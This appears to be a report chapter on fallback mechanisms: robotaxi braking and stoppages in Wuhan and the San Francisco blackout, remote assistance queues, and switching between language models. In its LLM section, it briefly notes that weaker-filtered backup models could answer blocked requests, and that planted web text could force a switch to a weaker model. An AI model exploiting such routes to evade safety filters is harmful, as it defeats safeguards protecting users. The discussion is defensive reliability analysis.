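| 1.0 s | 8.06 | 8.74 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 1.5 s | 27.44 | 46.65 | 6.24 | 7.19 |
| 2.0 s | 49.04 | 73.09 | 19.12 | 34.96 |
| 2.5 s | 65.13 | 86.09 | 37.44 | 82.63 |

When two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, their braking distances cancel out of the inequality in the two-car example, which leaves g > vτ. The follower therefore hits the car in front whenever the time gap between them is shorter than the reaction time. In the simple model's results for the harder braking, the 49 per cent at a two-second reaction time means, roughly, that the follower was less than two seconds behind in half of the recorded moments.

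The strength of the braking does not affect this condition if both cars brake equally hard. The study's own check is consistent with this. When both vehicles braked at 6.5 m/s², with a reaction time of one second and the intelligent driver model, 10.25 per cent of the moments ended in a collision, close to the 8.74 per cent at 3.41 m/s². The objection that real drivers can brake harder than 3.41 m/s² therefore matters only if they also brake harder than the car in front.

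Halving the front vehicle's braking helps an alert follower a great deal and a slow one much less. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, 37 per cent of moments end in a collision in one model and 83 per cent in the other. The higher figure deserves less weight because it comes from the intelligent driver model, which was built to reproduce traffic flow rather than crashes. Automatic emergency braking in the following car would prevent or soften some of these collisions, but the study leaves it out because it is unclear how many cars have it and how many drivers keep it switched on. The study also leaves out everything in front of the braking vehicle, so it can't show which braking strength is best overall.

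Under the guidance the researchers cite, a rear impact belongs in at least the lowest injury class once its speed exceeds a threshold between 4 and 10 km/h. A heavy truck behind makes a death more likely, even at low speed. The researchers argue that these collisions would add to those that already happen, since human drivers rarely brake so hard without a reason that others can see. A following driver can expect the car ahead to slow down in fog, but can't see when it has lost its connection.

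Sudden braking can also hurt people inside the car. TechCrunch obtained records from the US workplace safety agency and counted at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries for 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no apparent reason.

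These totals include ordinary hard braking as well as fallbacks, and they don't include the distance driven, so we can't calculate an injury rate from them. The cases closest to a fallback are the Zoox software shutdowns that SlashGear describes, in which the car brakes abruptly even at high speed. A passenger leaning forward to pick up a bag would probably fare worse in such a stop than a test driver who is belted in and watching the road.

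### The Wuhan stoppage of 31 March 2026

Late on 31 March 2026, police in the Chinese city of Wuhan began to receive reports of driverless taxis stuck in the middle of the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 were affected, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. A later commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives 80 to 100 and places them on main roads, including the city's second and third ring roads. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, so about a tenth of the fleet stopped.

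Some of the cars stopped on elevated roads. The doors could be opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media reported that some of them stayed inside for nearly two hours. According to ifeng, passengers couldn't get effective help through the SOS button or the telephone on the rear screen, and traffic police had to get them out. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026), a South Korean account, also mentions that emergency calls failed in some cars.

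Both accounts report rear-end collisions, and ifeng describes several in which the driver behind could not swerve in time. Police said that passengers left the cars safely and nobody was injured, which is compatible with collisions that only damaged cars. If "several" means three to five, then 3 to 6 per cent of the stops led to a collision. This estimate is rough because it relies on a commentary that names no source, and some drivers may have run into cars that had already been standing for a while.

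Even a much lower rate would matter when a hundred cars stop on the same evening. If each stop had a 1 per cent chance of causing a collision, independently of the others, the chance of at least one collision among 100 stops would be 63 per cent. The stops also interact, because each one blocks a lane that other drivers, or police on their way to a stranded passenger, might have used. According to an analysis by the Chinese technology publication 36Kr, reported by 김, a stop can be correct for a single car and still endanger a city's traffic when dozens of cars do the same. Tandon and colleagues list an earlier, smaller case in San Francisco in 2023, when around ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of North Beach.

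There are three accounts of the cause. Police cited a "system failure" the next day and said they were still investigating. Unnamed sources interviewed by the Shanghai outlet The Paper pointed to the cars' self-check safety systems. ifeng reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were.

The last two may describe the same event, because a self-check can detect a lost connection. But they could call for different repairs. If the self-checks raised a false alarm, Baidu has to fix the trigger. If the cars really lost the cloud, the trigger may have worked as intended, and the mistake was to respond with the stop that leaves the worst end state. Unless the cars needed the cloud to navigate, they still had the equipment to reach the roadside. Whatever cut the connection could also explain why the emergency calls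 failed, since they need a connection too. All of this is conjecture until someone publishes the technical facts. 김 still described the police conclusion as provisional on 15 July, and no official finding on the technical cause seems to have followed.

The reports also conflict on how long the service was down. Baidu's customer service confirmed on 1 April that it had suspended the service across the whole area. On 9 July, a hundred days after the stoppage, ifeng reported that most of the cars were still under covers in remote car parks. Six days later, 김 wrote that Baidu was resuming service in stages. On the separate question of permits, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported on 23 July that authorisation for robotaxis in China was in force again after a suspension of several months. If the permit suspension began after the Wuhan stoppage,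 it lasted less than four months. A national standard then awaiting approval would require cars to handle a lost connection on their own.

### Allowing remote operation only where the car can stop by itself

The braking simulation led members of the Braunschweig group to ask what a remotely operated car should do instead. In 2026 Brettin and colleagues, joined by a co-author from the remote-driving company Vay, proposed the rule outlined earlier, that a person may operate a car remotely only where the car can complete a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection. The rule covers both remote driving and remote assistance, in which the car still drives itself with advice from a person.

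In the paper's construction-site example, the connection fails while an operator is guiding the car through. The paper presents this as a dilemma. If the automated driving system can handle the site, the car doesn't need the operator, and if it can't, the operator has no backup. In the second case, the paper calls the car's condition after a disconnection "undefined". The car might stop harmlessly, hit a worker, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it.

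A good network makes this rarer but does not eliminate it. Suppose the site is 300 metres long and the car drives through at 20 km/h, which takes 54 seconds. If the connection fails once in ten hours of remote operation, it fails during 0.15 per cent of passages. In a fleet that makes 1,000 such passages a day, one or two cars a day would lose contact with their operator while driving through the site.

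Under the proposal, the operator may take the car into the site only if the car has a system that can bring it to an adequate stop anywhere along the route. Otherwise the car must stop or turn off while it is still inside its own domain. The same rule applies to weather. If rain begins halfway through the site and the stopping system cannot handle rain, the rain alone puts the car outside the permitted conditions. The rule therefore works only if something detects the boundary in time, and the proposal acknowledges that an operator could cross it unnoticed.

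They want a dedicated system for the stop, separate from the one that drives. ISO 23793-1 instead treats the manoeuvre as a function within the automated driving system. With a separate system, a flaw in the driving software need not disable the stop as well. The separate system also has a smaller task, because it only has to bring the car to rest within a short distance, not find the way out of the site. But it must still recognise workers, follow a temporary lane and pick a spot that does not block an excavator. Ordinary driver assistance can't do this, since lane-keeping requires a driver to supervise it and emergency braking only reduces the harm of an imminent collision. They concede that their stopping system would amount to Level 4 automation, which needs no human to fall back on and which companies often use remote operation to avoid building.

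In return, the car's safety no longer depends on radio masts that its maker does not control. Like the proposal, BSI Flex 1886, a British guide to remote operation, requires the car to have enough self-driving ability on board to complete a minimal risk manoeuvre when the link fails. The guide says that stopping in a straight line is "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in ...".

This rule shrinks the service area, though the paper doesn't estimate by how much. In its example of a motorway in Berlin, the automated system handles dry weather, the remote system with its stopping function also handles rain, and neither handles snow. An authority might then permit the service in summer and refuse it in winter. In a city, the loss could be larger than the share of closed streets suggests, because one closed section can block a whole trip. If 2 per cent of street sections are closed to remote operation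 at any time and a trip uses 30 sections that the car can't drive without help, only about 55 per cent of trips avoid all the closed ones (0.98³⁰, assuming that closures are independent). Detours would make many of the other trips possible, but not a trip to a house that can only be reached through a closed section. According to the paper, breaking the rule may be justified when staying put is more dangerous, as in a natural disaster.

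The hardest question is what counts as an adequate stop, and the paper leaves the design of the end state to others. According to ifeng, the cars in Wuhan did stop themselves without a connection. A lenient authority could accept that as a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the rule would then have permitted a hundred cars to stop in the middle of the road. To exclude such stops, the authority has to specify where a car may stop, how hard it may brake, and how many cars may stop at the same time.

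## Calling a person for help

When a car's software cannot resolve a situation, it can call a person for help before abandoning the trip. If the person responds correctly in time, the car avoids the stops described in the previous section. A private car with an automated motorway function prompts the person in the driving seat to take over, while a robotaxi sends a question to a remote assistant in an operations centre.

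### Handing control to the driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. When the driver has to take over, the system issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". A planned event, such as an exit on the route, may prompt the request, as may an unplanned one, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load that has fallen off a lorry. The system must also suspend any activity on the car's screens that is unrelated to driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which may begin no earlier than ten seconds after the request unless a severe failure requires immediate action.

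A takeover request is safe only if the car can handle the situation without a response from the driver. Suppose a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a fallen load 250 metres ahead and gives the driver ten seconds to take over. At constant speed, it would travel 361 metres in that time and reach the load after seven seconds. The car therefore has to start slowing down by itself, and braking at 5 m/s² would stop it in 130 metres. The regulation allows for this by requiring the active system to manage all situations, including failures.

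The ten-second figure also doesn't show how well the driver takes over. A driver can have both hands on the wheel and still not know that a lorry is overtaking. Once the driver has resumed control, the automated system is no longer ready to stop the car, so a hasty takeover can be worse than none. The rain that prompted the request may also obscure the driver's view.

### Asking someone far away

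Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes the role of its human assistants in *Advice, not control* (2026). They respond to specific requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and the driving software can use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about this work that month. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that if an assistant fails to respond for any reason, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo replied that its assistants answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers. Waymo certifies its assistants for particular kinds of request, so one of the 70 cannot always stand in for another.

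Both forms of the fallback depend on the same four assumptions, but these can fail in different ways.

| Assumption | Driver in the car | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| An alert person | The driver may be asleep or absorbed in something else | The assistant is at work, but knows only what the car transmits |
| A working link | A sound or warning inside the car | A mobile network, in both directions |
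| Enough staff | One driver for each car | A pool that the whole fleet shares |
| Enough time | At least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself | As long as the car can safely wait where it is |

Much of the public argument has been about the connection between the car and the remote assistant. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' replies, gives average one-way transmission delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds and notes that no federal standard limits them. Such delays matter a great deal when a person steers a moving car remotely, but much less when a stationary car needs a yes or a no, because the assistant takes longer than that to read the question.

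A quick answer can still be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car asked an assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus. But the car had been stopped, as the law required, until it called for help and received the wrong answer. Markey's report cites this case as a reason to doubt companies' assurances to his office that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

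### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday before Christmas, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic signals went dark. Waymo had built its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but in some cases the software sent a human assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to cross, and the car waited for the reply.

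The table combines Waymo's account to California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026) with San Francisco's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency also wrote on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic signals are already dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
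| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests climb well above the usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and ten minutes later one is still on hold |
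| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of driverless cars causing trouble reach their peak |

The arrangement worked for about five hours. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo doesn't say why requests surged at 5 p.m. One guess is that the software's confidence may have dropped in the dark, since the sun had just set.

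Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That figure counts stops, about two per car, but SFCTA, the county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both reported it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Since each stop lasted at least two minutes, together they lasted at least 53 hours. Nobody outside the company and its regulator can calculate the true total, because Waymo has not made the durations public.

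People had to fetch the remaining cars. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders made two. The city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car, and the transport agency thinks this is an undercount because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. The agency identified 42 incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the Saturday before. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

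Suspending the service at 5:55 p.m. didn't clear the streets, because a car heading to a depot or a parking space may still have to cross intersections where the signals are dark.

### Why the queue grew so fast

Waymo says a spike in requests created a backlog. The following example uses invented numbers to show how a backlog can grow from nothing to hundreds of cars. A fleet has 1,000 cars and 70 operators, and each request takes an operator one minute, so the operators can answer at most 70 requests a minute.

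Each car drives for a while, sends a request, gets an answer and drives on. Little's law, a basic result about queues, says that the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they pass through it multiplied by the average time each one spends there. If Z is the driving time between requests, R the time from a request to its answer (both in minutes), and X the number of requests answered per minute, then

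1,000 = X × (Z + R)

On an ordinary day, each car drives for 60 minutes between requests. Hardly any car has to wait for an operator, so R is one minute and X is 1,000/61, or about 16 requests per minute. At any moment, about 16 cars are stopped with an open request, and most of the operators are idle.

Then the signals go dark, and the driving time between requests falls to five minutes. Without waiting, the cars would make 1,000/6, or about 167, requests a minute, far more than the operators can answer. X therefore stays at its limit of 70, and the equation gives the delay as R = 1,000/70 − 5, or about 9.3 minutes. The number of cars stopped is 70 × 9.3, or about 650.

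| Driving time between requests | Time from request to answer | Cars standing |
|---|---|---|
| 60 min | 1 min | 16 |
| 20 min | 1 min | 48 |
| 10 min | 4.3 min | 300 |
| 5 min | 9.3 min | 650 |

Requests per driving hour rise twelvefold from the first row to the last, but the number of stopped cars rises fortyfold. Nearly all of that increase comes after the operators are fully occupied, which happens at a driving time of about 13 minutes. Until then, the service answers every request within a minute and has spare operators.

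Waiting for a person's answer is harmless when 15 other cars are also requesting help, but harmful when hundreds are. A single car can't detect the difference, because its sensors and link work and its question is the same in both cases. The safe operating conditions for this fallback therefore include how many cars are using it at once, which a test with one car can't reveal. This fits Waymo's experience, since the company says its confirmation checks had worked well in smaller outages.

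The example is simpler than a real city because it ignores how stopped cars can block each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. In that situation, one car may have to move before answering the next car's request is of any use. Smith suspected that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since introduced a form of triage.

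Smith had also considered whether the blackout had cut the cars off from their assistants. Waymo's account of slow answers suggests that the link held, unlike in Wuhan, where the cars reportedly lost contact with the cloud. Waymo told Markey that a car that loses the link can drive on and find a place to pull over. In San Francisco the answer was late, and the cars waited for it at the junction. Aurora's rule covers silence for any reason, so it treats a lost link and a late answer the same way.

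According to Smith, how the cars should be classified depends on what they do while they wait. If a car just pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3, which relies on a person as the fallback, is arguably more accurate than Level 4. He has also pressed for the definition of the minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard of safety.

### The emergency line and the hearing

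When a robotaxi is in their way, police and fire crews can call the operator's hotline for first responders. During the blackout, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor finally contacted the company directly.

According to SFCTA, Waymo told a hearing of a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026 that the hotline was slow because of the same surge in remote assistance requests. The surge that kept cars standing at junctions therefore also delayed the people trying to get them moved. The blackout also brought the fire department 801 calls in 24 hours instead of the usual 507, so its crews had the greatest need for clear streets when stopped cars were most likely to be blocking them.

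The hotline had failed before, on 8 June 2025, according to the transport agency. Dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. This weakens Waymo's description of the December events in its filing as a "novel challenge". Their scale was new, but the city had already found that it could not rely on the hotline.

Waymo's representatives apologised at the hearing, and its manager for incident response, Sam Cooper, took "full responsibility for the communication gaps". Fire officials said that assistants sometimes cannot move a car even when someone answers the phone, so the crew at the scene has to do it. Both sides agreed that firefighters should not have to do this work. The company would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many cars each assistant serves, or when it would have more capacity. Axios' *Waymo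 stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company had earlier claimed confidentiality for the number of stops, at a regulator's conference on 9 January, and published the number three weeks later.

A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood compared this with the wait of nearly an hour in December. He also asked how the city could depend on assistants in the Philippines during an emergency. Waymo answered that their location had played no part. The queue example supports this, since its result doesn't depend on where the assistants are. Distance could still matter in a disaster that damages long-distance connections.

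Koopman was harsher in Cyprus Mail (2025). "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem," he said, and he thinks regulators should demand proof that operators can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said that remote staff are there to help when the automated system does not respond as it should. She wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. Both experts would require operators to get further permits once a fleet grows beyond a certain size. Fleet size matters because a staffing level that works for 100 cars may not be enough when 1,000 cars all have the same problem at once.

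Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its rulemaking, because the cars had recognised dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases. This may well be true of individual crossings, but it doesn't address Koopman and Cummings' concern about what happens when many cars need help at the same time.

### Remedies and the risks they bring

One remedy is to call in more assistants. In the invented example, doubling their number to 140 during the blackout would still leave 300 cars standing, and eliminating the queue would take 167. Waymo says it can raise the supply of assistants to meet demand and has improved its staffing for major incidents, but Cooper could not give the hearing a figure. Waymo's requests went from normal to overwhelming within an hour, so reserves must already be trained and close to a desk. Staff assembled in a hurry are also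 more likely to give answers like the one in Austin.

An operator could instead let one person send the same instruction to many cars, for example by telling all those at a junction that the signal is out. If half the requests in the example no longer needed an individual answer, the driving time between requests would double to ten minutes and the number of standing cars would fall from 650 to 300. If three quarters no longer did, the queue would disappear. But a mistake would then affect every car that receives the instruction. Suppose an assistant gives one wrong answer in 1,000. If 1,000 cars request help separately, on average one gets a wrong answer. If they all receive a single instruction, there is a one in 1,000 chance that it is wrong for all of them. The same instruction may also not suit every junction, since police officers were directing traffic by hand at some of them during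 the blackout.

Waymo's main change is to have its cars ask for confirmation less often. The company says it "established these confirmation protocols out of an abundance of caution" in its early days and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there the reason the signals are dark and lets them cross with fewer requests. This reduces the requests that caused the queue, but it also removes a human check in the cases where the software was unsure. The loss of safety depends on how often the assistants would have answered no. Every company refused to tell Markey's office how often its assistants intervene, so outsiders can't estimate that loss. The marking must also be accurate and current. If power returns to some streets while the region is still marked, a car there has to follow a lit signal despite the marking.

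Waymo has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. The alert would give staff time to act before hundreds of cars are waiting, but it doesn't increase the number of requests they can handle.

A company can also reduce the number of cars on the road. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. In the example, 70 operators can serve 420 cars without a queue even when each car needs help every five minutes. About 350 of those cars would be driving at any moment, the same number as in the overloaded fleet of 1,000, so the other 580 cars add nothing to the service and only stand in the road. The company would have to withdraw these surplus cars before the queue forms, because afterwards they are stuck in it. But withdrawing them at the first sign of trouble leaves people without transport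 during an emergency.

A car could also stop waiting after a fixed time and drive itself to the kerb. That would have suited both a lost link and a long queue. But a car at the front of a dark junction may have to cross it or turn to reach a free kerb, and that is the manoeuvre it requested help with. If hundreds of cars reach their time limit within a few minutes, they will also need the same few places to stop.

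San Francisco's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to its software, to keep cars away from emergency scenes. On the evening of the blackout, the city sent two such messages about the fire near Grant Avenue, the first at 5:32 p.m. Eleven minutes later, a Waymo car was still blocking the avenue. At the hearing, Cooper would not commit to the connection. It would reduce calls to the hotline, but a false or badly drawn warning could redirect a whole fleet without anyone checking it.

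## Switching to another model or an earlier version

When a language model fails, an online service built on it can often continue within seconds by sending the request to a different model, without waiting for human help. If the trouble began with a new release, engineers or their monitoring software can also restore the previous version. Both fallbacks depend on the replacement working under the conditions in which the original fails, which are often unusual.

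### How a request reaches a backup model

The software that passes users' requests to a model commonly switches to a backup model when the first is too busy to answer in time, the server returns an error, or a safety filter flags the request. It then sends the same request, with the conversation so far, to the next model on a list.

Whether it makes sense to retry a request on a backup depends on why the first attempt failed. If one machine has crashed, the request will probably succeed on another. If the model is overloaded, switching moves the load to the backup. If a filter blocked the request, a backup with weaker filters might give the answer that the filter was meant to prevent.

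Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers an automatic switch only when a safety classifier, an automated filter, declines a request. According to its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, the service can retry the request on a model that Anthropic recommends for that type of request, or on up to three models that the developer has listed. If the first model is overloaded or returns a server error, the developer receives the error and has to handle it.

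The backup is often a less capable model. Anthropic can allow it to answer because the company sets each model's safeguards according to what that model can do. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a request to write an exploit (code that attacks a security hole) may move from Claude Opus 5 or 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, but a request to extract the model's internal reasoning is not retried on another model.

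The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch. The conversation then stays with the less capable model until the user changes it back. An attacker could presumably trigger a switch on purpose by planting text in a web page. This would resemble the attack on safety filters in *From Shield to Target*, except that the victim would get a weaker model instead of a frozen one. The app displays a notice when it switches. Users can turn automatic switching off, and a flagged message then pauses the conversation instead.

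### What changes with the model

Many applications depend on tool calls, which are structured text that names a function and supplies its inputs. If the backup model formats them differently, the application may fail or carry out the wrong action. Anthropic's service removes part of this risk by immediately rejecting a request if any backup on the developer's list lacks a feature the request uses. The developer learns of the mismatch before a backup is needed, but can use only features that every listed backup supports.

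Models also differ in how much text they can take in at once. If the main model accepts 400,000 tokens and the backup accepts 200,000, the backup works in a short test but fails in conversations longer than 200,000 tokens. Software can cut the conversation to fit, but the part it removes may contain an instruction such as "never delete customer records".

Some of what the first model produced may not reach the backup. When a Claude model stops partway through a streamed answer, the backup receives the text written so far, but not the tool calls. Anthropic tells developers to drop the application's own unfinished tool calls from the conversation. If the application had already acted on one of those calls, for example by sending a payment, it might do so again.

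A backup may also refuse requests that the main model would answer, or answer requests that the main model would refuse. Anthropic's service returns refusals as successful responses, so monitoring based on error rates misses them. The company advises developers to record refusals and answers from backup models separately and to raise an alarm when the two counts diverge.

Small differences in accuracy add up in long tasks. If the main model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the backup 97 per cent, a user will hardly notice the difference in a single answer. But over 20 steps with no chance to correct mistakes, the main model completes 82 per cent of tasks and the backup 54 per cent.

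A developer may also believe a fallback is in place when it isn't. *Fallbacks*, the documentation for a model-testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), states that the Claude fallback works only through Anthropic's own service. On the cloud platforms Bedrock, Vertex and Azure, and for batch requests, the tool ignores the setting and issues a warning. Anthropic adds that the setting does not carry over to model calls that a tool makes on its own, so each of those calls needs its own fallback.

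### The GPT-5 launch

A fault in the software that chooses between models can lower the quality of a service without taking it offline. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used several models and a router that switched to deeper reasoning when needed (Fortune, 2025). The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had broken and been out of service for "a chunk of the day", and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025).

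Altman's description fits a failure that users see as bad answers rather than error messages. In the same update, which Willison (2025) reproduces, he promised to make it clearer which model was answering and easier to turn on deeper reasoning manually. Both changes would help users notice such a failure and work around it.

### Failing open and failing closed

The safety filter can also break down. As with a slow filter, the service then either fails open and lets requests through unchecked, or fails closed and rejects them.

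Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its filter catches 95 of those. If the filter goes down for an hour and the service fails open, about four dangerous requests get through that the filter would have caught. If the service fails closed, nearly 42,000 requests go unanswered, almost all of them harmless. Failing closed is therefore better if one dangerous answer does more harm than about 10,500 rejections, which is easily true of help with a biological weapon but not of a rude joke.

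The averages hold only if people behave as usual during the outage. Attackers who notice that the filter is down will send more requests, which makes failing open worse than in the example. Failing closed also harms people in ways that a simple count doesn't show, such as someone who needs to know what to do about an overdose. A service can reduce both harms by choosing whether to fail open or closed for each kind of request, provided it can still tell them apart without the filter. It could also send everything to a weaker model while the filter is down, following the reasoning Anthropic applies to individual requests.

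Anthropic's fallback fails closed. If the backup model has reached its limit, the service doesn't try it and the original refusal stands. Suppose a developer's application makes 10,000 requests a minute, the classifiers decline 1 per cent, and the backup can take 200 a minute. The backup normally has twice the capacity it needs. If a widely reported security flaw triples the declined requests to 300 a minute, a third of them end in a refusal. This is safe, but the fallback covers a smaller share of declined requests when demand is highest.

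### How retries keep an overload going

Software usually retries a request that gets no answer. Retrying works well for brief, random faults, but it can prolong a short overload. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes this pattern, in which an event overloads a system, the system's reaction creates more work, and the extra work keeps the system overloaded after the event has passed.

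Suppose a service can process 1,000 attempts per second, and users send 600 requests per second. Their software retries a request up to three times if an answer takes too long. A 30-second network fault creates a backlog, so answers arrive after the software has stopped waiting, but the servers still spend time producing them. Each request now produces four attempts, or 2,400 per second in total, so the service stays overloaded after the network recovers.

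The operator can end this by admitting fewer than 250 requests a second, which keeps the total below 1,000 attempts at four per request, but almost 60 per cent of users would be turned away until the backlog clears. Turning off retries would also work. Allowing one retry per request would not, because 600 requests would still produce 1,200 attempts. At fewer than 250 requests a second, the service would have recovered without help. Between 250 and 1,000, it runs normally until something disturbs it, and researchers call this state vulnerable. Operators accept it because staying below 250 would mean keeping three quarters of their servers idle, which is expensive.

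Switching to a backup can have the same effect. In the following example, models A and B can each process 1,000 requests per second, and any request that fails on one goes to the other. As before, an overloaded model answers every request too late.

| Situation | Requests sent to A | Requests sent to B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 700 | 500 |
| A is down | Every attempt fails | 1,200 |
| A is working again | 1,200 | 1,200 |

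When model A fails, its requests fall back to model B and overload it. When A returns, it receives its own 700 requests per second and the 500 that have just failed on B, so it becomes overloaded too. Nobody gets an answer in time, even though the two models together could serve 2,000 requests per second and users are sending only 1,200. If the operator disables the fallback for a few minutes, A receives 700 requests per second and B receives 500, and both recover.

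Diverted requests can also take more work than ordinary ones. A service can cache, or temporarily store, the part of a conversation it has already processed. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that each model has its own cache, so after a switch the backup has to cache the earlier conversation from scratch.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. In over 55 per cent of the cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for instance by dropping requests. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade were metastable failures, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

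The researchers selected severe failures and had to judge the cause of some from very brief reports, so their survey can't show how often a retry does harm. It also covers cloud computing in general, not language models in particular, although the mechanism doesn't depend on what the servers compute. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) reports concern in the industry that such failures are becoming more common.

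### Amazon's case against fallback

AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by the engineer Jacob Gabrielson, explains why Amazon almost never uses a certain kind of fallback. He distinguishes failover, which repeats a request on another copy of the same service, from fallback, which uses a different mechanism to get the same result. His main example is an outage at Amazon's shop around 2001.

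Amazon's website had begun to show delivery times next to products. The database that held them couldn't handle so many queries, so engineers put a cache on each web server. If the cache failed, the server would query the database directly. This worked for months, but then all the caches failed at about the same time. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the delivery times. Instead, every web server queried the database, which locked up and took down the whole website. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped worldwide too.

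Gabrielson points out that the design made no sense, because engineers had added the cache to relieve a database that could not handle the load, and the fallback put the full load back on that database. A test that shut down one cache would not have revealed the problem, because the database could easily handle requests from a single web server.

From this he argues more generally that a fallback that rarely runs is likely to contain undiscovered faults, and that it runs for the first time when the system is already in trouble. By then its designers may have forgotten how it works. He would rather spend the effort making the main system more reliable, or return the error and let the calling program decide what to do. If a fallback is essential, he advises running it as often as possible in production, so that it becomes as familiar as the main path.

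A company could follow this advice by sending 2 per cent of its ordinary requests to the backup model every day. This would soon reveal wrong tool formats and worse answers, but it wouldn't test whether the backup could handle 50 times that load if the main model failed. The company would also need to reserve capacity and occasionally send all its traffic to the backup.

### When a backup is still worth having

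The argument for backups is that total failure is also harmful. Suppose the main model is unavailable 0.5 per cent of the time, or 44 hours a year, and the backup is unavailable 1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, both are down for 26 minutes a year. If one in ten of the main model's outages also disables the backup, the service is down for four to five hours a year, still far less than the 44 hours without a backup.

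Engineers at large cloud companies also report that such mechanisms usually work. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of one such company, credits retries, load balancing and similar methods with preventing or mitigating the vast majority of failures in the public cloud, with metastable failures as the rare exceptions. Brooker (2021), an AWS engineer, writes that more retries reduce the errors users see every day but can turn a small outage into a large one.

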